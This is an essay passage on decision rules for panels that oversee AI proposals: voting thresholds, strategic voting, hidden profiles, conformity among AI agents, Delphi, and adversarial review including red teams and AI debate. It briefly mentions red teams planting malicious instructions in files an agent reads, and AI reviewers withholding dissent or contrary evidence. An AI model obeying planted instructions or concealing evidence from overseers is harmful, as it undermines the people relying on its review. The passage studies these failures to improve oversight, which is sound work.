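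The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived the general condition for the best bar. If n reviewers are each right with probability p on safe and unsafe proposals alike, a is p/(1 − p), the prior odds of safety are o and a wrong approval costs c wrong refusals, then the best bar k satisfies

o × a^(2k − n − 2) < c < o × a^(2k − n).

For the standard panel, a = 4 and o = 9, so k = 4 gives the range from 36 to 576. If only one proposal in 100 is unsafe, the prior odds are 99 to 1, and the switch from three approvals to four comes at 396 rather than 36. A panel that sees mostly safe proposals can therefore require fewer approvals for the same potential harm.

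Sah and Stiglitz also found that, if reviewers are equally good at recognising safe and unsafe proposals, the best number of required approvals rises by about one for every two reviewers added. At a cost ratio of 50, the standard panel should require four approvals out of five, while a panel of nine reviewers of the same quality should require six. Better reviewers justify a requirement closer to a simple majority. If each of the five were right 90% of the time, three approvals would be enough at the same cost ratio. An organisation that still requires all five approvals as its reviewers improve may be refusing many safe proposals for little benefit.

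### What a higher bar cannot fix

These results change a good deal if the reviewers share errors. Suppose again that the five members have one shared judgement in 40% of cases. In those cases all five approve or all five refuse, so the bar makes no difference. The shared judgement is wrong 20% of the time, so these cases alone let through 0.4 × 20% = 8% of unsafe proposals. In total, the panel approves 11.5% of unsafe proposals with a bar of three, 8.4% with four and 8.02% with five. Raising the bar from four to five still cuts the share of safe proposals approved from 76% to 52%.

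The switching points are still 36 and 576, because the bar affects only the cases that reviewers judge independently. But the organisation can also refuse everything. With independent reviewers, refusing everything beats requiring unanimity only if a wrong approval is more than 9,216 times as bad as a wrong refusal. With the shared judgements, it beats a bar of four once a wrong approval is more than 82 times as bad, so requiring five approvals is never the best rule. Above 82, even a unanimous approval from this panel isn't good enough evidence to act on, and the organisation needs reviewers who look at something different.

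On such a panel, a unanimous approval is weaker evidence of safety than a vote of four to one in favour. The single dissent proves that the reviewers judged independently, so the odds of safety are 576 to 1. After a unanimous approval the odds are only 58 to 1, because the five votes may be one judgement repeated.

*When Consensus Acquits* makes a related argument about courts that someone may have captured. A captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when every judge votes to convict, so the best rule can be to acquit when the vote to convict is unanimous and convict when some judges dissent. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, had such a rule. Copying it for AI on the strength of this arithmetic would be a mistake, because the arithmetic assumes that reviewers share either everything or nothing. Among Kohli's nine AI reviewers, unanimous verdicts were right more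 often than divided ones. Unanimity is still a good reason to check whether the reviewers all relied on the same report.

### Requiring every approval or any one

Sah and Stiglitz compared committees, in which every member examines each proposal, with two kinds of organisation that examine proposals in sequence. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes up one level at a time and needs approval at every level. In what they call a polyarchy, it goes from one unit to the next until any unit approves it. A hierarchy has the same approval bar as a committee that needs all its members to approve, and a polyarchy has the same bar as a committee that needs only one, but the number of reviews is different. Five members of the standard panel would carry out five reviews per proposal as a committee, an average of 3.15 as a hierarchy, where the first refusal ends the process, and an average of 1.46 as a polyarchy,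 where the first approval ends it.

The savings come with delay, because a hierarchy approves a proposal only after each level has reviewed it in turn, while a committee can do all its reviews at once. Sah and Stiglitz therefore expect hierarchies to have the highest delay costs and committees the lowest.

For the standard panel, accepting any one approval is better than requiring all five if a wrong approval is less than nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible. That seems reasonable for business projects, where a bad investment usually loses a limited sum and a missed opportunity may be worth as much. Their judgement is a poor guide to proposals whose failure could hurt people outside the company.

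Organisations can create a polyarchy by accident. If a team may resubmit a refused request to different reviewers until one agrees, only one approval is needed, whatever the written rules require. Five reviewers like those on the standard panel would then let through 67% of unsafe requests. Attaching earlier refusals to every new submission is a simple remedy. The reverse applies to stopping a system, because if any one of five people can halt a training run, continuing it requires all five to consent. This suits cases where a needless halt does little harm.

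Anthropic's rule on marginal risk works like a hierarchy, since the board and the Trust consider the Risk Report after the two officers do. If the four reviewers were independent and each was right 80% of the time, requiring four approvals instead of two would reduce the share of unsafe proposals approved from 4% to 0.16%, but also the share of safe proposals approved from 64% to 41%. The real effect is surely smaller, because all four judge the same report.

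People may also read less carefully when they know that others must approve too. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that reviewers' error rates can depend on how the organisation works, but they hold those rates fixed in their main results. If requiring a fifth signature makes the other four reviewers careless, it could lead to more wrong approvals.

### Voting against one's own judgement

The analysis so far assumes that reviewers vote for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that a unanimity rule gives voters a reason not to. Their model is about criminal juries, where a conviction requires every juror's vote, just as approval here requires every reviewer's.

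When the standard panel requires five approvals, a reviewer who thinks a proposal is unsafe affects the outcome only if the other four approve, because otherwise the proposal fails anyway. Four honest approvals would raise the odds of safety to 2,304 to 1, and the reviewer's own doubt would lower them only to 576 to 1. The reviewer should therefore approve despite the doubt, unless a wrong approval is more than 576 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The same threshold determines when unanimity becomes the best bar, so honest voting under unanimity is rational only when the stakes are high enough to justify requiring it.

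If every reviewer reasons like this, an approval becomes weaker evidence, so reviewers with doubts will approve only some of the time. Suppose a wrong approval is as bad as 36 wrong refusals, and a panel of five must be unanimous. In equilibrium, where no reviewer can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone, reviewers who think a proposal is unsafe approve it 29% of the time. The panel then approves 1.4% of unsafe proposals and 46% of safe ones. If it required only four approvals and reviewers voted honestly, it would approve 0.67% of unsafe proposals and 74% of safe ones, so unanimity causes more errors of both kinds. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. In this example, a panel of three approves 0.8% of unsafe proposals, a panel of five 1.4% and a panel of ten 2.0%.

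Sah and Stiglitz had concluded ten years earlier that honest voting was each member's best strategy under simple conditions. But they compared it only with voting against one's evidence, not with approving regardless of the evidence. Strategic voting also does some good. Feddersen said in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that jurors who voted naively under unanimity would almost always acquit the guilty. In the example above, strategic reviewers approve 46% of safe proposals, compared with 33% for honest ones.

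*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that the model leaves out two features of real juries, one of which is the mistrial. If jurors have to be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, a lone dissenter causes a new trial instead of an acquittal. A juror's vote then matters both when all the others want to convict and when all the others want to acquit, and these situations give opposite reasons for departing from an honest vote.

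The other feature is communication. If reviewers tell each other what they found before voting, nobody has to guess what the others' votes mean. Suppose four members of the standard panel report that a proposal looks safe and one reports that it doesn't, and all five agree that a wrong approval is 100 times as costly as a wrong refusal. They all know that the odds of safety are 576 to 1, which is better than the 100 to 1 they need, so all five can honestly vote to approve. Coughlan shows that with either mistrials or communication, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer trial errors than any other rule.

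An oversight body can create the equivalent of a mistrial by treating a divided vote as a request for more evidence instead of a final refusal. This is easier when the organisation can wait for a decision. The communication argument depends on reviewers caring about the two errors to a similar degree. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to keep quiet about doubts, which would prevent the group from considering the evidence behind them.

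In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people voted by majority or unanimity, in some cases after deliberating. Each person had a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Without deliberation, the theory predicts that under unanimity, people whose clue points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual figures were a little over a third and just under half, so people did vote against their own evidence, but less often than predicted in the larger groups.

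The group verdicts contradicted Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory, because groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Under unanimity, small departures from the theory in how individuals vote have a large effect on the group's verdicts. If the doubters in a group of six vote to convict 65% of the time, each member votes to convict an innocent defendant 76% of the time, and all six do so 19% of the time. If the doubters vote to convict only half of the time, the group convicts an innocent defendant 7.5% of the time. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. So a unanimity rule probably protects against wrong approvals, but less than the table at the start of this section suggests.

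### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening provides large-scale evidence from real decisions. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram and each decides whether the woman should come back for further tests. Clearing a woman is like approving a proposal, so a missed cancer corresponds to a wrong approval and a false recall to a wrong refusal. When the readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman, which amounts to requiring both readers to clear her. In others, the readers discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or a third reader or a small group decides.

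*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening* (Dinnes and colleagues, 2001) reviewed studies comparing double with single reading. Double reading found 3 to 11 more cancers per 10,000 women screened. It increased recalls where either reader could order one, and decreased them where readers settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) analysed a year of results for 805,206 women at English centres that used arbitration. The first reader alone wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the recall rate to 4.08%. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had picked out. Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer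 women than the first reader alone would have.

Arbitration spared about 17,000 women the further tests they would have had if either reader alone could recall them. Some of these women may have had cancer, but a year of screening results can't show how many because they weren't tested further. Arbitration is clearly better than a single reader, but whether it is better than recall by either reader depends on how many cancers it dismisses and how much harm a false recall does.

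Arbitration, in which a third person decides only when two reviewers disagree, gives the same verdict as a majority of three but needs fewer reviews. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time and err independently disagree on 32% of proposals, so the average is 2.32 reviews per proposal instead of 3. A company could use this for an agent's code changes, with a senior engineer as the arbiter. The weak point is again shared errors, because the arbiter never sees a case on which the first two reviewers make the same mistake. People who review model releases also have far fewer cases to learn from than mammogram readers, who see thousands of similar images and often learn from later tests whether they were right.

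### Voting on the conditions or on the verdict

A panel must also decide which question to vote on. Suppose a coding agent may work unsupervised only if engineers can reverse its changes and monitoring would catch harmful ones. Three reviewers judge the two conditions as follows.

| Reviewer | Changes are reversible | Monitoring works | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
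| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a panel that votes on the conditions gives the agent permission, while a panel that votes directly on the verdict refuses it by two votes to one. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise when judges decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* describes a 2002 proof by Christian List and Philip Pettit that no voting procedure can always avoid such inconsistency if it allows members any combination of views, counts all members equally and treats every question alike.

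One commenter on the post objected that nothing is wrong with the refusal, because two different majorities each believe that one of the conditions holds, and no single majority believes that both do. The point about majorities is right, but it doesn't determine which vote is more likely to give the correct answer.

*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares voting on each condition with voting on the verdict, assuming that reviewers judge each condition independently and equally well. It counts wrong approvals in the hardest case, where exactly one condition fails. If each of three reviewers is right 80% of the time about each condition, voting on the conditions approves 80.3% of safe proposals and 9.3% of unsafe ones. Voting on the verdict approves 70.5% of safe proposals and 6.9% of unsafe ones.

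Alabert and Farré prove that voting on the conditions is better if the rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals matter equally. With three reviewers, voting on the verdict becomes better once the rate of wrong approvals gets a share of the total weight that exceeds the reviewers' accuracy. At 80% accuracy, it must get more than four times the weight of the rate of wrong refusals. If only one proposal in ten is unsafe, this means that a wrong approval must be more than 36 times as bad as a wrong refusal. With five reviewers, the threshold rises to about 55 times. Voting on the verdict therefore works much like raising the bar for approval.

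Votes on the conditions also tell a developer what to fix. A panel can record both these votes and a vote on the overall decision, provided it agrees in advance which is binding. Otherwise, the chair can choose the outcome by choosing the question. The two results can differ even more when there are more conditions. OpenAI, for example, set three for going ahead with its large training run. If three reviewers each doubted a different condition, every condition would pass by two votes to one, although all three thought the run should stay on hold.

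## Having reviewers confer until they agree

A vote uses only the reviewers' conclusions, while a discussion can also bring out the facts and reasons behind them. Coughlan's defence of unanimity, for example, depends on jurors telling each other what they know before they vote. How well a consensus procedure works depends mainly on whether reviewers mention what only they know and whether those who disagree keep saying so.

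### From private judgement to verdict

Suppose the standard panel is deciding whether a coding agent may change production code unsupervised. Each reviewer first studies the request alone and writes a provisional verdict with reasons. Without this record, nobody can later tell what the discussion changed. The reviewers then share what they found, preferably discussing facts, such as an outage caused by a similar agent, before verdicts. Afterwards, each reviewer privately records a second verdict. If it differs from the first, they also name the fact or argument that changed their mind.

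A stopping rule sets how much agreement is enough, such as a simple majority, two thirds or everyone. It should also specify what must happen before the discussion may end. *Consilience* (2026), a study of how to steer discussions among AI agents, lists judging whether a consensus has enough support as a separate task, alongside bringing out unshared evidence and considering dissent. If two of the five reviewers have barely spoken, agreement among the other three is a poor reason to stop.

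The rule for deadlock can decide the most contested cases. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), AI agents whose vote was tied held another round of discussion. If they still had no decision when the rounds ran out, the first agent's answer won, so its place in the order gave it the casting vote. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) required three agents to agree unanimously but accepted a two-thirds majority at the turn limit, when two agents could outvote the third.

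If reviewers can't agree on an oversight decision, the proposal can be refused, which gives every reviewer a veto, or the case can go to someone else with both sides' reasons. Approving by default would be dangerous, because a proposal's supporters would only have to hold out until time ran out.

### Facts that only one reviewer knows

Discussion is most valuable when the reviewers know different things. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with three jurors that is easy to adapt to the coding agent. Suppose three reviewers all know of two reassuring test results, and each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. One has seen the agent delete a log file, another knows that last month's backups failed, and the third knows that monitoring misses one of the servers. Each reviewer has two reasons to approve and one to refuse, so all three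 vote to approve, but together they have two reasons to approve and three to refuse. Neither weighting the votes nor requiring more of them for approval would help, because the vote is already unanimous.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985 in experiments where groups of students chose between imaginary candidates for student president. The experimenter knows which candidate is best, but gives every member facts that together favor a different one. The group can find the best candidate only by pooling the other facts, which individual members hold.

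Groups often fail to bring up facts that only one member knows, partly because fewer people can mention them. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all five know comes up 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points out that groups also tend to repeat shared facts once someone has mentioned them.

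The main summary of this research is Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact. Lu and colleagues also found that groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations, and decided better when they brought up more of the unshared ones. These experiments use problems designed to mislead, so the figures show how badly discussion can fail but don't estimate how often it does in ordinary meetings.

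A facilitator can help a group find the right answer even without knowing it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Without help, all three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups. This rose to 56.5% when an AI model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

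It is less clear that the groups did better because they shared more. Between them, members held six private facts about the best candidate. Unaided groups mentioned 1.7 of these on average. Groups mentioned 2.3 when the model addressed everyone and 1.9 when it wrote privately, though the difference between 1.9 and 1.7 could easily be chance. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so part of the gain may come from facilitated groups being unanimous more often.

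AI reviewers have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, wrote or adapted 65 hidden-profile problems for groups of AI agents. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. One of the places is across a bridge, and all four agents know that the hotels there are ready with supplies. Only one agent knows that the water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so an agent may not realise that its fact matters until it hears the other.

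Li and colleagues first tested people and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on three problems. People were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 was right 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% when it had all the facts from the start. Across all 65 problems and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% and single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

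Further tests traced the failure to agents not sharing what they knew. When each agent had to disclose everything it knew in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 problems rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. In a test on three problems, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy to only 46.7%. When the agents were given more rounds of discussion instead, accuracy on those problems was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20.

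A real reviewer who has worked on a system for years knows thousands of facts about it, can't disclose them all, and has to guess which ones matter. A lighter procedure that Li and colleagues tested is therefore more useful. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 problems, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 72.7%. The test involved only AI agents, but a human panel could easily do the same, for instance by having each member submit a short list of facts before the meeting.

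### Doubts that reviewers keep to themselves

Reviewers can also stay silent because the others disagree with them. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants gave that wrong answer too about a third of the time, although the right one was obvious. When one actor answered correctly, participants conformed only about a quarter as often. On a review panel, a single colleague who voices a doubt may therefore make it much easier for others to voice theirs.

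*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically when silence of this kind ruins a discussion. Each agent privately holds either the right or the wrong answer and sees what some of the others say. An agent who disagrees with the majority repeats the majority's answer instead of its own with probability c. If it does, it comes to believe that answer with probability a. An agent who states its honest opinion may reconsider when it sees others disagree. The net correction rate γ (gamma) measures how strongly such reconsideration favours the right answer over the wrong one.

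If almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who privately hold the right answer by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The term ca stands for the correct agents whom the group loses to conformity, and (1 − c)γ for those it gains because someone spoke up. The correct minority grows only if c is below the critical rate

c* = γ/(γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the critical rate is about 55%. If agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, the correct minority grows by 16% per round at first, but if they hide it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17% per round and the group settles on the wrong answer.

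Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on hidden-profile problems with nine AI models. They compared what each agent told the group with the answer it gave when queried privately. Agents hid their disagreement more often when instructed to value cohesion and less often when instructed to be honest. The further their silence rose above the critical rate, the less the group gained from discussion. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents to always repeat the majority's answer almost eliminated the gain. Forcing them to always state their private answer helped only one model, because the others' public and private answers already matched.

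Asking AI reviewers to speak up therefore solves only part of the problem. Models that reason before answering were fairly open about their disagreement, but readily adopted the majority's answer in private too. They tended to share evidence that supported their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful. This result is surprising, and it doesn't measure how well such models judge a case alone, but an organisation shouldn't assume that a more capable model is a more independent panel member.

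### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, experts exchange views without meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s for forecasting. A coordinator asks each expert separately for an estimate and the reasons for it, then sends everyone a summary without names. The experts revise their estimates in private, and the coordinator repeats the process until the answers stop changing or a fixed number of rounds is complete. The result is usually the median of the final estimates, so the experts don't have to agree.

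Suppose five reviewers estimate the chance that a coding agent will cause a serious outage within a year, and answer 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 40%. In an open meeting, the reviewer who said 40% might give in, especially if the most senior reviewer said 2%. Under Delphi, that reviewer can keep the estimate without anyone knowing whose it is. But if the coordinator reports only the median of 3%, the reviewer faces nearly as much pressure as in a meeting. The coordinator also has to pass on the reason for the 40%, perhaps an earlier outage that never reached the official log. The other reviewers can't question that person directly, so a badly written summary can keep them from learning the reason.

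Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999 and concluded that Delphi groups generally did better than ordinary discussion groups and averages of separate estimates, but they found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. Anonymous feedback can also fail. Mansuri and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and others in which people who learned each other's estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate. Delphi is therefore most promising when reviewers share their reasons along with their estimates, and it suits questions of degree, such as how likely a safeguard is to fail, better than a final choice between approval and refusal.

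Kaesberg and colleagues tested something similar with AI agents. Each agent wrote its own answer, then saw the others' latest answers in every later round but could not talk to the other agents. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, this method was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary discussion. Having every agent draft an answer before the discussion raised accuracy by 3.3 points. The tests used a small model from 2024, but both results support collecting private judgements first.

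### Whether discussion improves on a vote

An organisation that already collects private judgements could count them instead of asking reviewers to confer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a majority vote of five AI agents with several forms of discussion on seven sets of questions. With one small model, a single agent was right 72.1% of the time on average, the best form of discussion reached 73.8% and a vote without discussion reached 76.9%. With another, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Most of the apparent gain from discussion over a single agent therefore came from having five answers to count.

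Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem similar to a classic problem about drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each member of the standard panel has an urn with eight balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". To answer, a reviewer draws a ball at random and puts it back. After hearing all five answers, including their own, each reviewer adds one matching ball per answer. On average four of the five answers are right, so the urn then holds 12 "right" balls out of 15, which is still 80%. Chance can make the reviewers more or less accurate in any one round, but their expected accuracy never changes.

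The majority's accuracy can even fall, because all five reviewers add the same balls and their later answers become correlated. In this example, a majority vote is right 94.2% of the time before discussion and 93.2% after one round. The loss is small, but it means that conferring leaves the reviewers with fewer effective votes.

The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a reviewer's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the people they listen to, which is true if all reviewers start out alike and everyone hears everyone. The second is that each answer counts as one more vote, whatever argument comes with it. In this model, a reviewer who mentions last month's failed backups has no more influence than one who just says "refuse". Hidden-profile problems violate the second assumption, which is why disclosure can improve accuracy so much there. Choi and colleagues'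 agents all saw the same question and had no private facts to exchange.

Later papers look for conditions under which discussion does raise expected accuracy. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that it can if agents privately criticise what they hear and this criticism tends to favour the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more influence to confident agents, which helps if confidence is higher for correct answers. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, object that models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so giving confident agents more influence could strengthen a mistaken majority. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both Choi and colleagues' theorem and a proof by Hu and others that discussion can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. The two results are compatible,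 because discussion improves accuracy only if something in it favours correct answers, such as a new fact or a reviewer who can recognise a bad argument.

Choi and colleagues found a possible case of this themselves. When they gave agents different professional roles, the best discussion of medical questions was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for voting. On mathematics questions, voting was still more accurate.

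### Consensus and voting among AI reviewers

Discussion can end in either a consensus or a vote. To compare the two, Kaesberg and colleagues kept the agents, instructions and questions the same and varied only the decision rule. Three agents, all running the same model, either discussed each question until enough of them agreed or discussed it for three rounds and then voted. On average, consensus was 2.8 points better on three tests of knowledge, and voting was 13.2 points better on three tests of reasoning. The table shows each test separately, for a small and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3.

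| Test | Ahead with the small model | Ahead with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| General exam questions (MMLU) | Consensus by 2.3 points | Voting by 1.1 points |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Consensus by 4.9 | Consensus by 2.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Consensus by 1.3 | Consensus by 0.6 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | Voting by 13.1 | Voting by 13.5 |
| Questions needing several steps (StrategyQA) | Voting by 0.2 | Voting by 1.0 |
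| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | Voting by 26.4 | Consensus by 1.3 |

Voting's advantage on reasoning comes almost entirely from two tests, murder mysteries and reading comprehension. The murder mystery result is misleading because the small model failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules. The larger model followed them, and voting's lead disappeared. Reading comprehension is therefore the only test where voting is far ahead with both models. Even there, consensus did better on questions that the text could not answer, and stricter consensus did better still. That may matter for oversight, where the right response is often that the evidence does not settle the question.

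The decision rule also affected how long the agents talked. Consensus took an average of 1.42 rounds and voting took 3.38, because agents could not vote before the third round. The comparison is therefore partly between short and long discussions. In a separate test, Kaesberg and colleagues found that more rounds before a vote slightly lowered accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison on 264 questions about Japanese civil law. Three agents decided whether a legal provision supported a given statement. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over three years of test questions.

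| Model | Single agent, plain question | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The two larger models did better with consensus and the two smaller ones with voting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that capable agents correct each other's mistakes, while weaker ones agree too readily. This is plausible, but it rests on four models, and both larger ones belong to the same family. The comparison with a single agent matters more for choosing a procedure. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with either form of discussion than alone, and so did Qwen3-32B, the best model when working alone.

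Neither study supports a general rule that consensus suits some subjects and voting others. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of discussion among AI agents and concluded that researchers had settled on their usual designs by convention rather than systematic comparison. An organisation would do better to test both consensus and voting on its own past cases, with a single reviewer as the baseline.

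### Recognising false agreement

Very quick agreement is one warning sign. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts, the first agent misread an exception in a law on deadlines. The second agreed because the statement mirrored the exception, the third called it a direct restatement, and none of them checked the wording again. But speed alone proves little, since agents also settled some difficult questions correctly in the first round, after one of them noticed a clause that an agent working alone had overlooked. Quick agreement is much more suspicious if the reviewers' private verdicts differed beforehand, which is another reason to record those verdicts.

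A stronger sign is that reviewers change their minds when nobody has told them anything new. In another transcript, all three agents gave the correct answer in the first round. One then objected that the statement contained a condition missing from the law, the other two repeated the objection, and all three switched to the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call it "blind conformity" when a minority abandons its own reasoning to match the majority. Reviewers who change their verdict should therefore name the fact or argument that persuaded them, and the chair should check whether it answers their original concern. An unexplained change is not always a mistake, because the minority may have been wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), however, changes that overturned a wrong majority added most to accuracy, although they were less common.

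The tone of a discussion is a poor guide to whether anyone has changed their mind. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three AI models discuss political and social questions. When told to be friendly, the models expressed strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in more than 90% of comparisons. The questions were matters of opinion, so Qian could not measure accuracy.

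High confidence at the end of a discussion can mislead in the same way. An organisation can check this by comparing reviewers' confidence in past verdicts that proved right with their confidence in those that proved wrong. If there is little difference, it should ignore their confidence. The original split of votes may be more informative. For some of Nguyen and colleagues' models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and divided votes 48% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. A panel loses this information if it records only its final consensus.

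Someone who hasn't followed the discussion may find it easier to question the result. Kaesberg and colleagues asked AI agents whether they wanted to challenge a group's final answer, and agents that had seen the discussion challenged it less often than those that saw only the answer. But the challenges did not make the answers more accurate, so a fresh reviewer probably needs new evidence as well as permission to disagree.

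## Appointing someone to argue against approval

Votes and discussions catch mistakes only if somebody disagrees, and when reviewers make the same mistakes, often nobody does. When the members of the standard panel share one judgement in 40% of cases, about 70% of their wrong approvals by majority vote are unanimous, compared with fewer than 1% when reviewers are independent. Adversarial review tries to address this by assigning someone to argue against approval.

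### Four kinds of opponent

A panel deciding whether to let a coding agent change production code unsupervised could test the request in several ways. A devil's advocate argues for refusal, whatever their own view. A separate critic examines the request, then agrees with it or objects. A red team tries to make the agent fail in a copy of the system, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a file the agent will read. In a two-sided debate, one person or AI model argues for approval, another argues for refusal, and a judge decides.

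A devil's advocate objects to safe and unsafe proposals alike, so the panel can learn only from the arguments, not from the fact that someone objected. A critic objects only when they think a proposal is flawed, so their objection is itself evidence against approval. If the critic's errors are independent of the panel's, the critic is in effect one more reviewer who has to give reasons. The Anthropic staff who look for weak methods and gaps in a draft Risk Report are critics in this sense.

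A successful red team gives the panel a demonstration that anyone can repeat. An unsuccessful one is harder to interpret, because the agent may be safe or the team may be weak. If 90 of every 100 such agents are safe, the odds that an agent is safe start at 9 to 1. If a team that can break 70% of unsafe agents, and no safe ones, finds nothing, the odds rise to 30 to 1. The same result from a team that can break only 20% of unsafe agents adds little evidence, raising the odds to about 11 to 1.

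### The case for advocates

The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained in 1999 why two partisans can gather better evidence than one neutral investigator. Suppose the company will run a limited trial of the agent unless it learns of a strong reason to approve the request or a strong reason to refuse it. If it learns of both, they cancel out and the trial goes ahead. A search on either side takes a week and turns up a strong reason half of the time, and the company can reward an investigator only for changing the decision. An investigator who has found a reason to approve has earned the reward, and would lose it half of the time by also searching for a reason to refuse. The investigator therefore does better to stop there, or to hide any reason to refuse that a second search finds. If the company instead hires two people, rewarding one for approval and the other for refusal,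 each has an incentive to search.

Advocates may still hide evidence that hurts their own side, so the procedure relies on their opponents being able to find it. In most oversight decisions, the team that wants approval already fills one of the two roles. The argument therefore supports appointing a devil's advocate to fill the other, and giving that person time to look for flaws and something to gain by finding them.

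Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

An example shows why that might be true. Suppose a model argues in 1,024 steps that a code change is safe, one of the steps is false, and the judge has time to check only one. The opponent asks the model to state what the first 512 steps establish, then points to the half that contains the error. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds a single step remains. The judge checks that step and finds that it is false, however persuasive the whole argument sounded. If all 1,024 steps had been true, the last step would have passed the check whichever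 halves the opponent chose.

### Arguments too long to check

The example works only if the opponent knows which half contains the error. An opponent who can tell that the argument is wrong, but not where, has to guess, and a single random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false step. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated. In 2025, Irving and two colleagues proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true instead of locating the flaw. This method relies on its own assumptions, which a real proposal may not meet.

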